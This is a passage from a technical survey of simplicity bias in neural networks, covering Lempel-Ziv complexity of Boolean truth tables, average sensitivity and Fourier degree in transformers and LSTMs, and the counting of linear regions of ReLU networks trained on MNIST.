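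With seven inputs, a random perceptron therefore has a 25% chance of computing a table with fewer than 32 ones, compared with about two in a billion for a table filled by coin flips. Unbalanced tables also have short formulas, because a formula can list the few inputs in the smaller class. So the theorem proves that a bias towards short formulas exists, whereas the coding-theorem argument only predicts the form of a bias that is already there.

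Depth strengthens the effect. For infinitely wide ReLU networks without constant terms, the 2019 paper proves that adding a layer never raises the average entropy and usually lowers it. In experiments with many layers, nearly all the probability went to the two constant functions. The paper found one exception, a perceptron without a constant term whose inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Opposite inputs then have opposite outputs, so every table is balanced. This exception disappeared with more layers.

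Among functions whose truth tables have the same number of ones, a preference for simple functions remains. In the perceptron experiments, the seven most probable balanced functions were those that copy a single input bit, but they were considerably less probable than the most probable functions overall. This preference was also weaker when the weights came from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one, although the theorem about the number of ones holds for both. The bias beyond entropy thus seems smaller than the entropy bias and more dependent on how the weights are drawn.

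For trained networks, entropy is not the whole explanation, because error in the test on balanced targets rose with generalization complexity as well as with LZ complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the 64 training examples with replacement, which gives about 50 different inputs, and counted errors over all 128 inputs. A learner that memorizes its examples and guesses the rest would therefore have an error of about 30%, not 50%.

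Mingard and colleagues' later experiments with tanh networks separate low LZ complexity from an imbalance between ones and zeros less well. To make targets with a wide range of LZ scores, they shuffled strings with a chosen number of ones. A shuffled string usually has a low LZ score only if it has very few ones or very few zeros, so the simple targets in their main plot of error against complexity are mostly unbalanced. They acknowledge this, and in some experiments that capped complexity they used balanced repeating targets, such as 10011010 repeated sixteen times.

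### Whether the cancellation depends on the scale

The nearly flat distribution over LZ complexity means that the bias of ordinary networks toward simple functions roughly cancels the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. The strength of the bias and the rate of growth both depend on the complexity measure. For example, the constants a and b in the simplicity-bias bound change from one measure to another.

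If we changed the units by doubling every LZ score, then with each additional point the probability of a function would fall half as fast and the number of functions would grow half as fast, so the two effects would still cancel.

Stretching the scale unevenly, however, can change the shape of the distribution, as the perceptron without a constant term shows. If we measure complexity by the size of the smaller class in the truth table, then with seven inputs each size from 1 to 63 has a probability of 2/128, so the distribution is flat except at the two ends. Entropy ranks the tables in the same order, but if we divide the entropy scale into ten equal intervals, the distribution is far from flat. The top interval contains 47 of the 128 possible numbers of ones and 37% of the probability, while the bottom one contains three and 2% of the probability.

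The difference here is a factor of about 16, which is small compared with the many orders of magnitude between tanh networks with small and large initial weights. Mingard and colleagues repeated that comparison with entropy and Boolean expression complexity. The distributions differed in detail, but under each measure the networks with large weights were much closer to random tables than those with small weights. This contrast therefore holds under all three measures, but the near-flatness depends on the LZ scale.

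Even on that scale, part of the argument relied on extrapolation. A sample of 100 million random strings contains practically none with low complexity, so the researchers drew a straight line on a logarithmic plot from the sampled strings down to the two constant ones. In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate the missing numbers using a series of falling complexity limits. At each limit, their program repeatedly flips a random bit of a string, keeps the change only if the string stays below the limit, and records how often the string is also below the next limit. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion of all strings that fall below each limit. For example, if one string in eight passes each of forty limits, then 8⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻¹²⁰ of all strings fall below the last one.

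For LZ complexity and lengths from 64 to 640 bits, the logarithm of the number of strings rose almost linearly over much of the range below the peak, as assumed in the extrapolation. The estimates also agreed with a full count of all 2³⁰ strings of 30 bits. This study sampled strings and used no neural networks, so it tests the part of the argument about counting strings but not the part about which functions networks tend to learn.

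### Estimates from small Turing machines

The best-known alternatives to compression estimate Kolmogorov complexity from the output of very small programs. The coding theorem method runs a very large number of small Turing machines (simple abstract computers) and counts how often they output each string. By the coding theorem, frequent outputs should be simple, so a string that appears with frequency m gets a complexity of −log₂(m). Unlike LZ complexity, this method can in principle detect a short rule that produces a string without repetition.

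The cost of the simulations limits the method to very short strings, so the block decomposition method cuts a longer string into blocks, typically of 12 bits, and combines their values:

BDM(x) = sum over the distinct blocks of [CTM(block) + log₂(number of times it occurs)]

where CTM is the value from the coding theorem method. According to Erturk and colleagues, the values for 12-bit blocks run from about 25.6 to 37.5. A constant string of 200 bits has 16 full blocks, all the same, so it scores 25.6 + log₂(16) = 29.6.

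A new block therefore adds at least 25.6 points to the score, while a repeated block adds at most 1. In a sample of 10,000 strings of 200 bits, the number of distinct blocks alone explained 99.8% of the variation in the score, so for strings longer than 12 bits the method comes close to counting distinct blocks.

This is a serious weakness for truth tables. If we ignore the eight bits left over after ten full blocks, the function that copies the last of seven bits has one distinct block and scores at most 41. The function that copies the fourth-last bit repeats every 16 entries, which doesn't line up with blocks of 12, so it has four distinct blocks and scores at least 107. Their LZ scores are 21 and 28.

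Erturk and colleagues compared the measures on 200-bit strings drawn evenly from all levels of complexity. Strings with low block decomposition scores usually had low LZ complexity too, but many strings with low LZ complexity had high block decomposition scores. LZ complexity agreed much better with context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the bits before it and measures complexity by how many bits it takes to encode the string using those predictions. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods work quite differently.

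The choice between the 1976 and 1978 versions of Lempel-Ziv matters more than one would expect from tests on random strings. On a common scale from 0 to 200, flipping one bit of a random string changed the 1976 score by 2.5 on average and the 1978 score by 3.0. For strings drawn evenly from all levels of complexity, the 1976 score changed by 6.6 and the 1978 score by 35. One flipped bit in a truth table is one misclassified input, so the 1978 version would make a network that learned a simple rule with a single mistake look far more complex than it is.

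Studies that apply these estimators to neural networks usually measure something other than the learned function, such as the network's weights. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) rounds each weight to a few binary digits, puts all the first digits in one table, all the second digits in another, and so on, then adds up the tables' block decomposition scores. In networks with up to a billion weights, the total fell as the networks learned and rose when they overfitted. The paper also describes work by Sakabe and colleagues (2026) on networks with binary weights, in which an estimate of this kind tracked training more closely than entropy did.

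These results concern the weights. Reordering the units of a layer leaves the learned function unchanged but rearranges the tables of digits, which can change their scores. A falling score shows that training makes the stored weights more regular. It is not direct evidence that the learned function becomes simpler, and it cannot confirm or refute the LZ results on truth tables.

### The dispute over the seven-bit setting

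A different objection, which applies whatever the compressor, is that we can learn little about real networks from tiny Boolean problems. One referee raised it when *Nature Communications* reviewed the article by Mingard and colleagues, and the journal published the exchange in a *Peer Review File*. The referee called a network with seven Boolean inputs and ten layers of 40 units extremely unrealistic, found the image results too preliminary to support the claims, and suggested a title that named only the Boolean setting. The referee still held this opinion after two replies.

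The researchers compared their setup to the Ising model, a simplified model of magnetism that physicists use because it keeps the essential behaviour. They argued that the small system contains the full puzzle, since 2⁶⁴ functions fit 64 training examples and the network can be made to overfit. They also cited matching results for infinitely wide networks and added an experiment on a network with 128 Boolean inputs, which they say behaved similarly.

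Two other referees recommended publication. One liked the simple setting but asked for the larger experiments to be more prominent and for a statistical test of whether the predicted and measured complexity distributions match. The other accepted the link between simplicity and generalization on Boolean tasks, but at first questioned how much was left to explain, because existing theory already covers much of the behaviour of infinitely wide networks. Rewriting the introduction resolved that concern.

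The analogy justifies testing a mechanism in a small system, as the experiments with different initial weights do. It doesn't establish that the same mechanism dominates in large networks trained on images or text. The added network narrows this gap but cannot close it with the same measure, because a truth table for 128 inputs has 2¹²⁸ entries, too many for any compressor to process.

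## Sensitivity, influence and Fourier degree of learned Boolean functions

Average sensitivity is the average number of input bits whose flip changes a function's output. Researchers can estimate it from a sample of inputs, whereas a compression measure requires the whole truth table. Average sensitivity also does not depend on the order of the truth table. It has become a common measure of the complexity of Boolean functions learned by transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

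### Flipping one bit at a time

The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is the number of bits whose flip changes the output there:

s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

Average sensitivity is the mean of s(f, x) over all 2ⁿ inputs. The influence of bit i is the fraction of inputs for which flipping that bit changes the output. Average sensitivity equals the sum of the n influences, because both the average and the sum are the number of input-bit pairs for which flipping the bit changes the output, divided by 2ⁿ.

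The majority rule on three bits has sensitivity 0 at 000 and 111 and sensitivity 2 at the other six inputs, so its average sensitivity is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. Flipping a bit changes the result when the other two disagree, which happens on half of the inputs, so each bit has influence 1/2 and the three influences also add up to 1.5.

Average sensitivity ranges from 0 for a constant function to n for the parity of all n bits. A uniformly random Boolean function has an average sensitivity of about n/2. Many papers divide average sensitivity by n, which gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output.

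### Writing a function as a sum of parities

If we write 0 as −1 and 1 as +1, for inputs and outputs alike, every Boolean function is a unique sum of products of its input bits:

f(x) = Σ c_T · χ_T(x)

Here T runs over all groups of input bits, and χ_T(x) is the product of the bits in T, which is their parity up to a sign. The coefficient c_T is the average of f(x)·χ_T(x) over all inputs, so it measures how well the parity of that group predicts the output. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, give the expansion of three-bit majority:

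Maj(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

The Fourier degree is the size of the largest group with a nonzero coefficient, here 3.

Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every product that contains it and leaves the others alone, so the output changes by twice the sum of those terms. This change is 0 or ±2, and a quarter of its average square is the influence of bit i. Different parities are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, so the cross terms in the square average to zero, and the influence of bit i is the sum of c_T² over the groups that contain it. Adding up the influences counts each group once for every bit in it:

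average sensitivity = Σ |T| · c_T²

For majority, the three single bits contribute 1 × ¼ each and the triple contributes 3 × ¼, so the total is again 1.5. The squared coefficients of a Boolean function add up to 1, so average sensitivity is a weighted average of group sizes and cannot exceed the degree. For some functions of seven bits, it is far below the degree.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Fourier degree | Inputs with sensitivity 0 |
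|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if all bits are 1 | 0.11 | 7 | 7 | 120 |
| Copy one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 2.19 | 4 | 7 | 58 |
| Parity of all bits | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Degree and maximum sensitivity bound each other. Results by Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy from the early 1990s imply that maximum sensitivity is at most about the square of the degree. The converse, known as the sensitivity conjecture, stayed open for almost thirty years, until Hao Huang proved in 2019 that the degree is at most the square of the maximum sensitivity. A function with a high degree therefore cannot have low sensitivity at every input.

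These bounds are too loose to convert one score into the other. The degree is also fragile, because one tiny coefficient can set it. The function that outputs 1 only if all seven bits are 1 has degree 7, but the seven-bit group has about 0.02% of the total squared weight. Abbe and colleagues therefore use the degree profile, which lists the total squared weight at each group size. For three-bit majority, the profile is ¾ at size 1, 0 at size 2 and ¼ at size 3.

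### Estimating sensitivity from a sample

For inputs of more than ten bits, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, averaged the sensitivity over 10,000 random strings. It takes less computation to draw random pairs of a string and a bit and record how often flipping the bit changes the output. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is at most 0.005 on the scale from 0 to 1, regardless of string length.

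Sampling gives averages but misses rare behaviour. For example, the AND of 40 bits has maximum sensitivity and degree 40, but a sample will almost certainly give an average sensitivity of exactly zero. Sampling can also estimate any single coefficient c_T, but there are 2ⁿ of them.

### How far a random network is from changing its answer

A function has low sensitivity if most inputs are several bit flips away from any input with a different output. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd proved in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) that wide ReLU networks with random weights typically compute such functions.

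Their informal argument starts with the network's output before thresholding, which is approximately normal over random weights, with some variance Q. Flipping one of the n input bits changes this output by a random amount with variance at most about 4Q/n. If successive changes were independent, their total variance after h flips would be at most about 4hQ/n, which reaches Q at h = n/4. Changing the answer should therefore take at least about n/4 random flips, and simulations gave about n/3. Well-chosen flips can change it much sooner, but for large n the nearest input with a different answer is still at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away on average. In a truth table filled by fair coin tosses, the nearest such input is one flip away, and random flipping finds one after two steps on average, for any n.

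The simulations used networks with two hidden layers of n units. An exhaustive search around random inputs found that flipping a single bit could change the output for 45% of the inputs with 50 bits, 38% with 100 bits and 29% with 150 bits. This share is the critical sample ratio at a radius of one flip. It is practically 100% for truth tables of the same size filled in by coin flips.

De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, using images of 784 black or white pixels. The networks reached 98.8% accuracy on new images. For random pixel patterns, the fewest pixel flips needed to change a network's answer remained close to the 4.3 that the theory predicts for untrained networks, but real digits needed many more. In a set of 20 trained networks, the average was 10.5 flips for correctly classified test images and 2.3 for misclassified ones. Sensitivity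 on random inputs can thus be a poor guide to sensitivity near the data.

The proof covers other activation functions, but with tanh the distance to the nearest input where the output changes can shrink exponentially with the number of layers. This fits the chaotic behaviour of deep tanh networks with large weights.

### Random and trained transformers against LSTMs

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate all positions of its input to one another at once, while an LSTM reads the input one position at a time and updates a memory.

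With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the random transformers had much lower sensitivity than the random LSTMs, which were less sensitive than random truth tables. Even 12-layer transformers tended to be less sensitive than one-layer recurrent networks. With the smaller initial weights that practitioners use, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the gap narrowed. On five-bit inputs, about one random LSTM in 30,000 computed parity, more than 60,000 times the rate for random truth tables, but none of ten million random transformers did.

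The difference persisted after training. The researchers trained both architectures on 1,000 randomly labeled 40-bit strings until they made no errors. Sensitivity rose in both during training but ended lower in the transformers. Both had fitted the same labels, so the data alone cannot explain the gap.

### The lowest-degree function on unseen inputs

Training data often leave part of the input space empty, and several functions of different degree may then fit equally well. Suppose x₁ is +1 in every training example and the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄. The target then equals x₂ + x₃x₄ on the training data. Abbe and colleagues call this second function the min-degree interpolator because, among all functions that fit, it has the least squared weight on the largest groups of variables, with ties broken by the weight on the next largest groups, and so on. They proved that training leads to this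 solution in certain cases for three simplified models, including two-layer linear networks, and found a similar tendency in experiments with transformers.

Their majority example shows what this can do to generalization. If the first two bits are never both 0 in training, the min-degree interpolator is

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)

The polynomial agrees with majority on the six remaining inputs but has degree 2 rather than majority's 3. On the unseen input 000 it gives −3, which has the right sign, but on the unseen input 001 it gives +1, which has the wrong sign.

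Whether this function is simpler than majority depends on the measure and on whether the output is thresholded. Before thresholding, it has a lower degree than majority, but its average sensitivity by the formula above is higher, at 2.5 compared with 1.5. After thresholding, it becomes the rule "output 1 if the third bit is 1 or the first two bits are both 1", which has a lower average sensitivity than majority (1.25) but the same degree (3).

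The same bias may explain why networks trained on short strings fail on longer ones. If the later positions never vary in training, the data contain no information about their effect, and the min-degree interpolator leaves out any interaction with them that isn't needed to fit the data. However, Abbe and colleagues report that very large learning rates can leave more weight on large groups, and that the bias can fade when the target depends on many bits.

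### Why long parities are hard for transformers

Transformers can represent the parity of long strings but rarely learn it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces this difficulty to the way the architecture combines its inputs. Attention takes a weighted average over all n positions, so flipping one bit typically changes the result by only about 1/n. Layer normalization, which divides activations by their standard deviation, can amplify this change if the standard deviation is close to zero. But a small change in the weights then moves the standard deviation away from zero and removes the amplification. The weights that compute a highly sensitive function are therefore isolated, and most nearby weights compute much less sensitive functions.

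Hahn and Rofin made this precise with a measure of sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. For Boolean outputs of ±1 and very long inputs, they proved that however small the step,

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width

The first term is 1 for parity. As n grows, it goes to zero for majority, whose average sensitivity grows like √n, and for the function that copies the first bit.

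They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, using ten initializations for each function and length. For parity, sharpness grew steadily with length. Sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly grew when the task was to compute the majority, copy the first bit or average the bits. In 39 successful runs on the parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

They also tested how transformers label inputs outside the training set. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by random functions, then had them label all 1,024. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the targets, especially with the smallest training sets. New transformers trained on all 1,024 labels also ended in flatter regions when the labels came from these functions rather than the original targets.

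The difficulty disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate results. To compute parity, it outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays small. With this method, sharpness remained low even for strings of about 300 bits. The theorem concerns transformers that compute the answer in one pass. It describes the loss landscape near a solution and doesn't predict whether training will find that solution.

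Average sensitivity can hide differences between inputs. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, instead count how many inputs have each sensitivity from 0 to N, where N is the input length. In their main theorem, layer normalization divides by the exact standard deviation. With probability 1, a random transformer with L layers of width D then has at least

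N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs with sensitivity 0 once N is large enough. A random truth table has at least one such input with a probability of only about 63%, so the result reflects the architecture and not just the number of functions of each kind.

For long enough inputs, the theorem rules out any function whose value can always be changed by flipping a single bit, if the transformer's output must stay a fixed distance from the threshold. This includes full parity, sparse parities (which depend on only a few of the bits) and even copying the first bit, whose average sensitivity is only 1. It doesn't rule out majority, which has a higher average sensitivity but many inputs where no single flip changes the output. The trained transformers still learned to copy the first bit reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem gives no length at which they must fail, so we can conclude little from it about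 tasks of practical size.

Practical implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with this constant cannot compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin at every length. This makes the limit of infinite length an even less direct guide to which functions are easy to learn.

### Replacing words and image patches

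Measuring sensitivity on text requires a substitute for flipping bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues tried three methods on networks trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In two, they replaced each word ten times with a random word from the vocabulary and measured either how often the predicted label changed or how much the output probabilities changed. In the third, they added random noise to the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and counted label changes.

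All three scores rose during training, as on Boolean data. Both word-replacement scores correlated positively with the gap between training and test accuracy, but the embedding-noise score did not correlate meaningfully with it. Transformers ended up less sensitive than LSTMs on random Boolean functions, but not on these reviews.

A random word often turns a sentence into nonsense, so the score partly measures what a network does with text that no one would write. Using a language model to choose plausible words would avoid this, but the score would then also depend on the language model. A related measure for Boolean functions, block sensitivity, is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that flipping all the bits in any one group changes the output. Michael Hahn, Dan Jurafsky and Richard Futrell (2021) adapted it to sequences of varying length to estimate how difficult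 language tasks are.

Image classifiers raise the same problem. One can replace a patch, a small square of the picture, with grey, noise or a patch from another image, and each choice moves the picture a different distance from the data. Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) extended sensitivity beyond Boolean functions. According to the summary in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), they found that lower sensitivity correlated with better robustness and flatter minima of the loss. This does not establish that lowering a network's sensitivity would make it more robust.

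*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) proposes replacing average sensitivity with noise stability. In its standard Boolean form, noise stability measures how well a function's outputs agree before and after each input bit is flipped independently with probability p. It equals Σ (1 − 2p)^|T| · c_T², where c_T is the Fourier coefficient for the group of bits T, so weight on large groups lowers it most. At p = 0.1, it is 0.73 for three-bit majority and 0.51 for three-bit parity.

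In text, a counterpart of degree is the order of an interaction, meaning the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) involved. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made copies of a natural-language data set that preserve interactions only up to a chosen order. Transformers learned the low-order interactions first and kept improving on higher-order ones after their error on the low-order ones had levelled off. Unlike the replacement scores, this method takes into account how many tokens a network combines.

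### When the training inputs contain errors

A bias toward low sensitivity can lead a network to learn the wrong function. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on inputs whose bits were each flipped with probability p, but kept the labels of the clean inputs. They then tested the networks on clean inputs to see whether they had learned the target function.

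Even with unlimited data, the best predictor from corrupted inputs may differ from the target function. Suppose the target outputs 1 only if both bits are 1, and noise flips each bit independently with probability p = 0.3. When the corrupted input is 11, the clean input was also 11 with probability 0.7² = 0.49, which is less than half, so always answering 0 makes the fewest errors. In the parity expansion, noise multiplies the coefficient of a group of bits T by (1 − 2p)^|T|, which weakens large groups most and leaves the constant term unchanged. For random functions of n bits, with n large, the best predictor at p = 0.2 has an average sensitivity of about 0.34n, compared with 0.5n for the target.

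Parity and majority on an odd number of bits are exceptions. Parity has only one Fourier coefficient, and weakening it doesn't change the best answer. With 2,000 examples of sparse majorities, such as the majority of five bits among 40, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits among 20 from corrupted inputs more often than LSTMs did.

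These successes were not typical. On 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, transformers mostly failed to learn the target, although they predicted the labels of corrupted inputs almost as well as possible. This failure alone is weak evidence of a simplicity bias, because any learner that minimizes error on corrupted inputs would tend toward the simpler function.

Peters and colleagues therefore built a target function for which a much less sensitive alternative has almost the same error on corrupted inputs. Transformers converged on the alternative. LSTMs also failed to learn the target, but because they memorized the training data. When the researchers changed the loss to reward sensitivity, transformers could learn the target, but only if the reward had about the right strength. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity can determine which of two functions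 a model learns when both fit almost equally well. However, it used a single specially constructed target, and the reward did not generally help when the target was the majority of four bits among 30, where the simpler alternative was much more accurate on corrupted inputs.

### Whether low sensitivity makes a function learnable

Whether a less sensitive function is easier to learn depends on the architecture. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs on two functions of 40 bits, using 30,000 examples of each. The parity of four of the bits has average sensitivity 4, and the parity of all 40 has average sensitivity 40. The Transformers learned the four-bit parity but failed on the full one. The LSTMs learned the full parity easily, but on the four-bit parity they fitted every training example and stayed close to 50% accuracy on new ones.

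The researchers then mixed the two tasks in one data set of 30-bit strings, where the first bit decided whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of just four of them. LSTMs fitted all 15,000 training examples. On new strings, they were right almost every time on the full parity but only half the time on the sparse one. The reverse was true of transformers.

LSTMs can fail on even simpler functions. When trained to copy one bit of a long string, they scored below 75% accuracy on new strings at the longer lengths tested (up to 700 bits). An LSTM can compute full parity by carrying a single bit of memory along the string, but a sparse function requires it to track positions. How easily a network learns a function therefore depends on how well the function suits the network's architecture.

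Low sensitivity is not enough for transformers to generalize either. They learned the four-bit parity from as few as 2,500 examples, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. But with 1,000 examples, they overfitted in every run. They also generalized poorly when five of 100 bits were relevant. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the success of transformers on sparse parities.

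The parity expansion suggests why sparse parities are hard to learn despite their low sensitivity. In the majority of five bits, each relevant bit has a coefficient of 3/8 and agrees with the output on 69% of inputs, so a learner can discover the relevant bits one at a time. In a parity, each bit agrees with the output half the time, and so does the parity of any smaller group of bits. The learner has to find the one relevant group of four among the 91,390 in a 40-bit string. Adding irrelevant bits makes this search harder, but leaves the average sensitivity at 4 and lowers the average sensitivity divided by the string length n. Known lower bounds on gradient-based learning also grow as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits.

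The amount of data and training matters as well. *Sometimes less is more* tested transformers and plain feedforward networks on parities of half the input bits. Both reliably learned the parity of eight bits among 16 from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings. For nine bits among 18, the transformer's result depended on the training budget:

| Training examples | Training steps | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
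|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The transformer memorized the training data when it had too few examples, and failed to fit the data when it had many examples but few training steps. The feedforward networks could use the larger data set within 10,000 steps and learned parities of up to 11 of 22 bits. The transformer and the feedforward networks also differed in size and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. But the target has an average sensitivity of 9 in all four rows of the table, yet accuracy on new examples ranges from chance to perfect.

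## Counting the linear regions of ReLU networks trained on MNIST

Lempel-Ziv complexity and average sensitivity suit binary inputs. For continuous inputs, such as the grey levels of an image, we can instead count the linear pieces that make up a ReLU network's function. A function with more pieces can bend in more places.

### How ReLU units divide the input space

A unit in the first hidden layer computes ReLU(w·x + b), so it is on wherever w·x + b is positive. The boundary w·x + b = 0 is a point if the input is a single number, a line if it is a pair, and in general a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. In n dimensions, m hyperplanes in general position (as randomly placed ones are) create

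C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

cells, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m hyperplanes. Three lines divide a plane into 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 cells, and 60 lines divide it into 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831. When m is much larger than n, the sum is close to mⁿ/n!, which is 1,800 for the 60 lines. When m is at most n, it equals 2^m, so every combination of units being on or off occurs somewhere.

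The boundaries of units in deeper layers bend. Within a region where no earlier unit switches on or off, the earlier layers compute a single linear formula, so a later unit's boundary is flat. The boundary changes direction where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, because the formula changes there. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call these boundaries bent hyperplanes in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. Unlike a flat boundary, a bent one can cross a straight line several times, so a deep network can have many more regions than a shallow one with the same number of units.

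### Six definitions of a region

An activation region is a set of inputs on which the same units are on. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network computes one linear formula. Neighbouring activation regions can share a formula, for example if a whole later layer is off in both, so a network can have fewer linear regions than activation regions. Hanin and Rolnick prove that it never has more. They also show that, for almost all weights, two activation regions have different formulas if each has at least one unit on in every layer.

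Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use that can give different counts. They illustrate them with a network that has two inputs, x and y, and no biases. The first hidden layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(y) and h₃ = ReLU(−y). The second computes ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ − h₃), ReLU(h₂) and ReLU(h₃), and the output is the first of these minus the second plus the third. This simplifies to

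f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x))

The function is 0 in the upper left quadrant, −x in the wedge where y > x > 0, and −y everywhere else.

| Definition | What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same units on | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but only if it has full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | A piece in the smallest division into convex pieces with one formula each | 4 |
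| Open connected region | A largest possible open, connected set with one formula | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest possible closed, connected set of full dimension with one formula | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs with the same formula, connected or not | 3 |

The count of 7 includes the two halves of the line y = 0, where the units for y and −y are both off. The other five regions are the upper left quadrant, the two lower quadrants, and the two wedges of the upper right quadrant. The formula −y holds on three of these five. Those three together span 225°, so their union is not convex, and under the third definition, covering it takes two pieces.

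The last three definitions agree here, but not always. Another function in the same paper has nine open connected regions, eight closed connected regions and seven affine regions. One reason the counts differ is that two separate areas with the same formula count as one closed connected region if the formula also holds on a line joining them. Stargalla and colleagues trace several small errors in earlier papers to such differences. One is an author's claim that an algorithm works for closed connected regions, when it works for open connected regions.

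The first two definitions depend on the weights, while the other four depend only on the function. For example, a unit with an outgoing weight of zero adds a boundary, and therefore activation regions, without changing the output. In networks with random weights the two kinds of count are usually close, so many papers use them interchangeably.

### How many regions a deep network can have

The function T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. If a second layer applies T to the result, the output rises and falls twice and has four linear pieces. Each further layer applies T again and doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers with two units each give 1,024 pieces, whereas a network with one hidden layer would need 1,023 units to produce as many.

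In 2014, Guido Montúfar, Razvan Pascanu, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio extended this folding to several inputs. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates their construction, which produces p^(n₀(L−1)) regions. The network has n₀ inputs and L − 1 hidden layers, and p is the number of folds per input in each layer, about the layer's width divided by n₀. The number of regions grows as a power of the width and exponentially with depth.

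With two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, p is 10 and the construction gives 10⁶ regions. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) quotes an upper bound from earlier work, which assumes that every layer cuts every existing region as often as possible. Here the bound is (1 + 20 + 190)³, or about 9.4 million, so the maximum lies between one million and 9.4 million.

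### How many regions a random network has

These maxima require carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick instead asked how many activation regions a network with random weights has on average. For a network with N units in total and d inputs, where N is at least d, they proved that in any sufficiently large cube

average number of regions / volume of the cube ≤ (T·N)^d / d!

where T here is a constant, not the folding function above. The depth of the network does not appear in the formula. The theorem has three main conditions:

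- The weights and biases have continuous distributions, and no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks.
- The slope of each unit's input signal stays moderate on average, everywhere in the input space.
- The biases are spread out, so that they are not very likely to fall in any particular narrow range.

Along a straight line through the input space, a new region begins wherever the signal arriving at some unit crosses the threshold set by that unit's bias. Suppose the signal moves up and down by a total of 2 along a stretch of the line, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of width 4. The average number of crossings is then at most 2/4 = ½. If the signal instead swings 100 times within a band of height 0.02, its total movement is also 2. A threshold in that band is crossed 100 times, but a random threshold lies there with a probability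 of only 0.5%, so the average is still ½. To have many regions, a network needs either very steep signals or thresholds close to the values around which the signals oscillate, and random weights rarely provide either.

Each unit thus adds a limited number of boundaries to a line of a given length, and the number of regions grows in proportion to N along a line and as N^d in d dimensions. With the usual scaling of random weights, the slopes have about the same size in every layer, so a unit contributes about as many boundaries in a late layer as in an early one. This suggests that a deep network has about N^d/d! regions over the whole input space, the same as a network with one hidden layer. Unlike the theorem, this estimate rests on an informal argument.

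The theorem is not useful for the full input space of MNIST. The images have 784 pixels, so d = 784, and when the number of neurons N is smaller than d, the bound becomes 2^N, the number of possible on-off patterns. The informative tests therefore use lines and planes through the input space.

### What happens during training on MNIST

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of various shapes on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They repeated each training run ten times and counted the activation regions on five planes per run. Each plane passed through the origin (an all-black image) and two random training images.

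To count the regions in a plane, they began with a single region and added the units one at a time, starting with the first layer. Within an existing region, the signal arriving at a new unit is linear, so the unit's boundary cuts the region in two if the signal is positive at some corners and negative at others. Otherwise the region stays whole.

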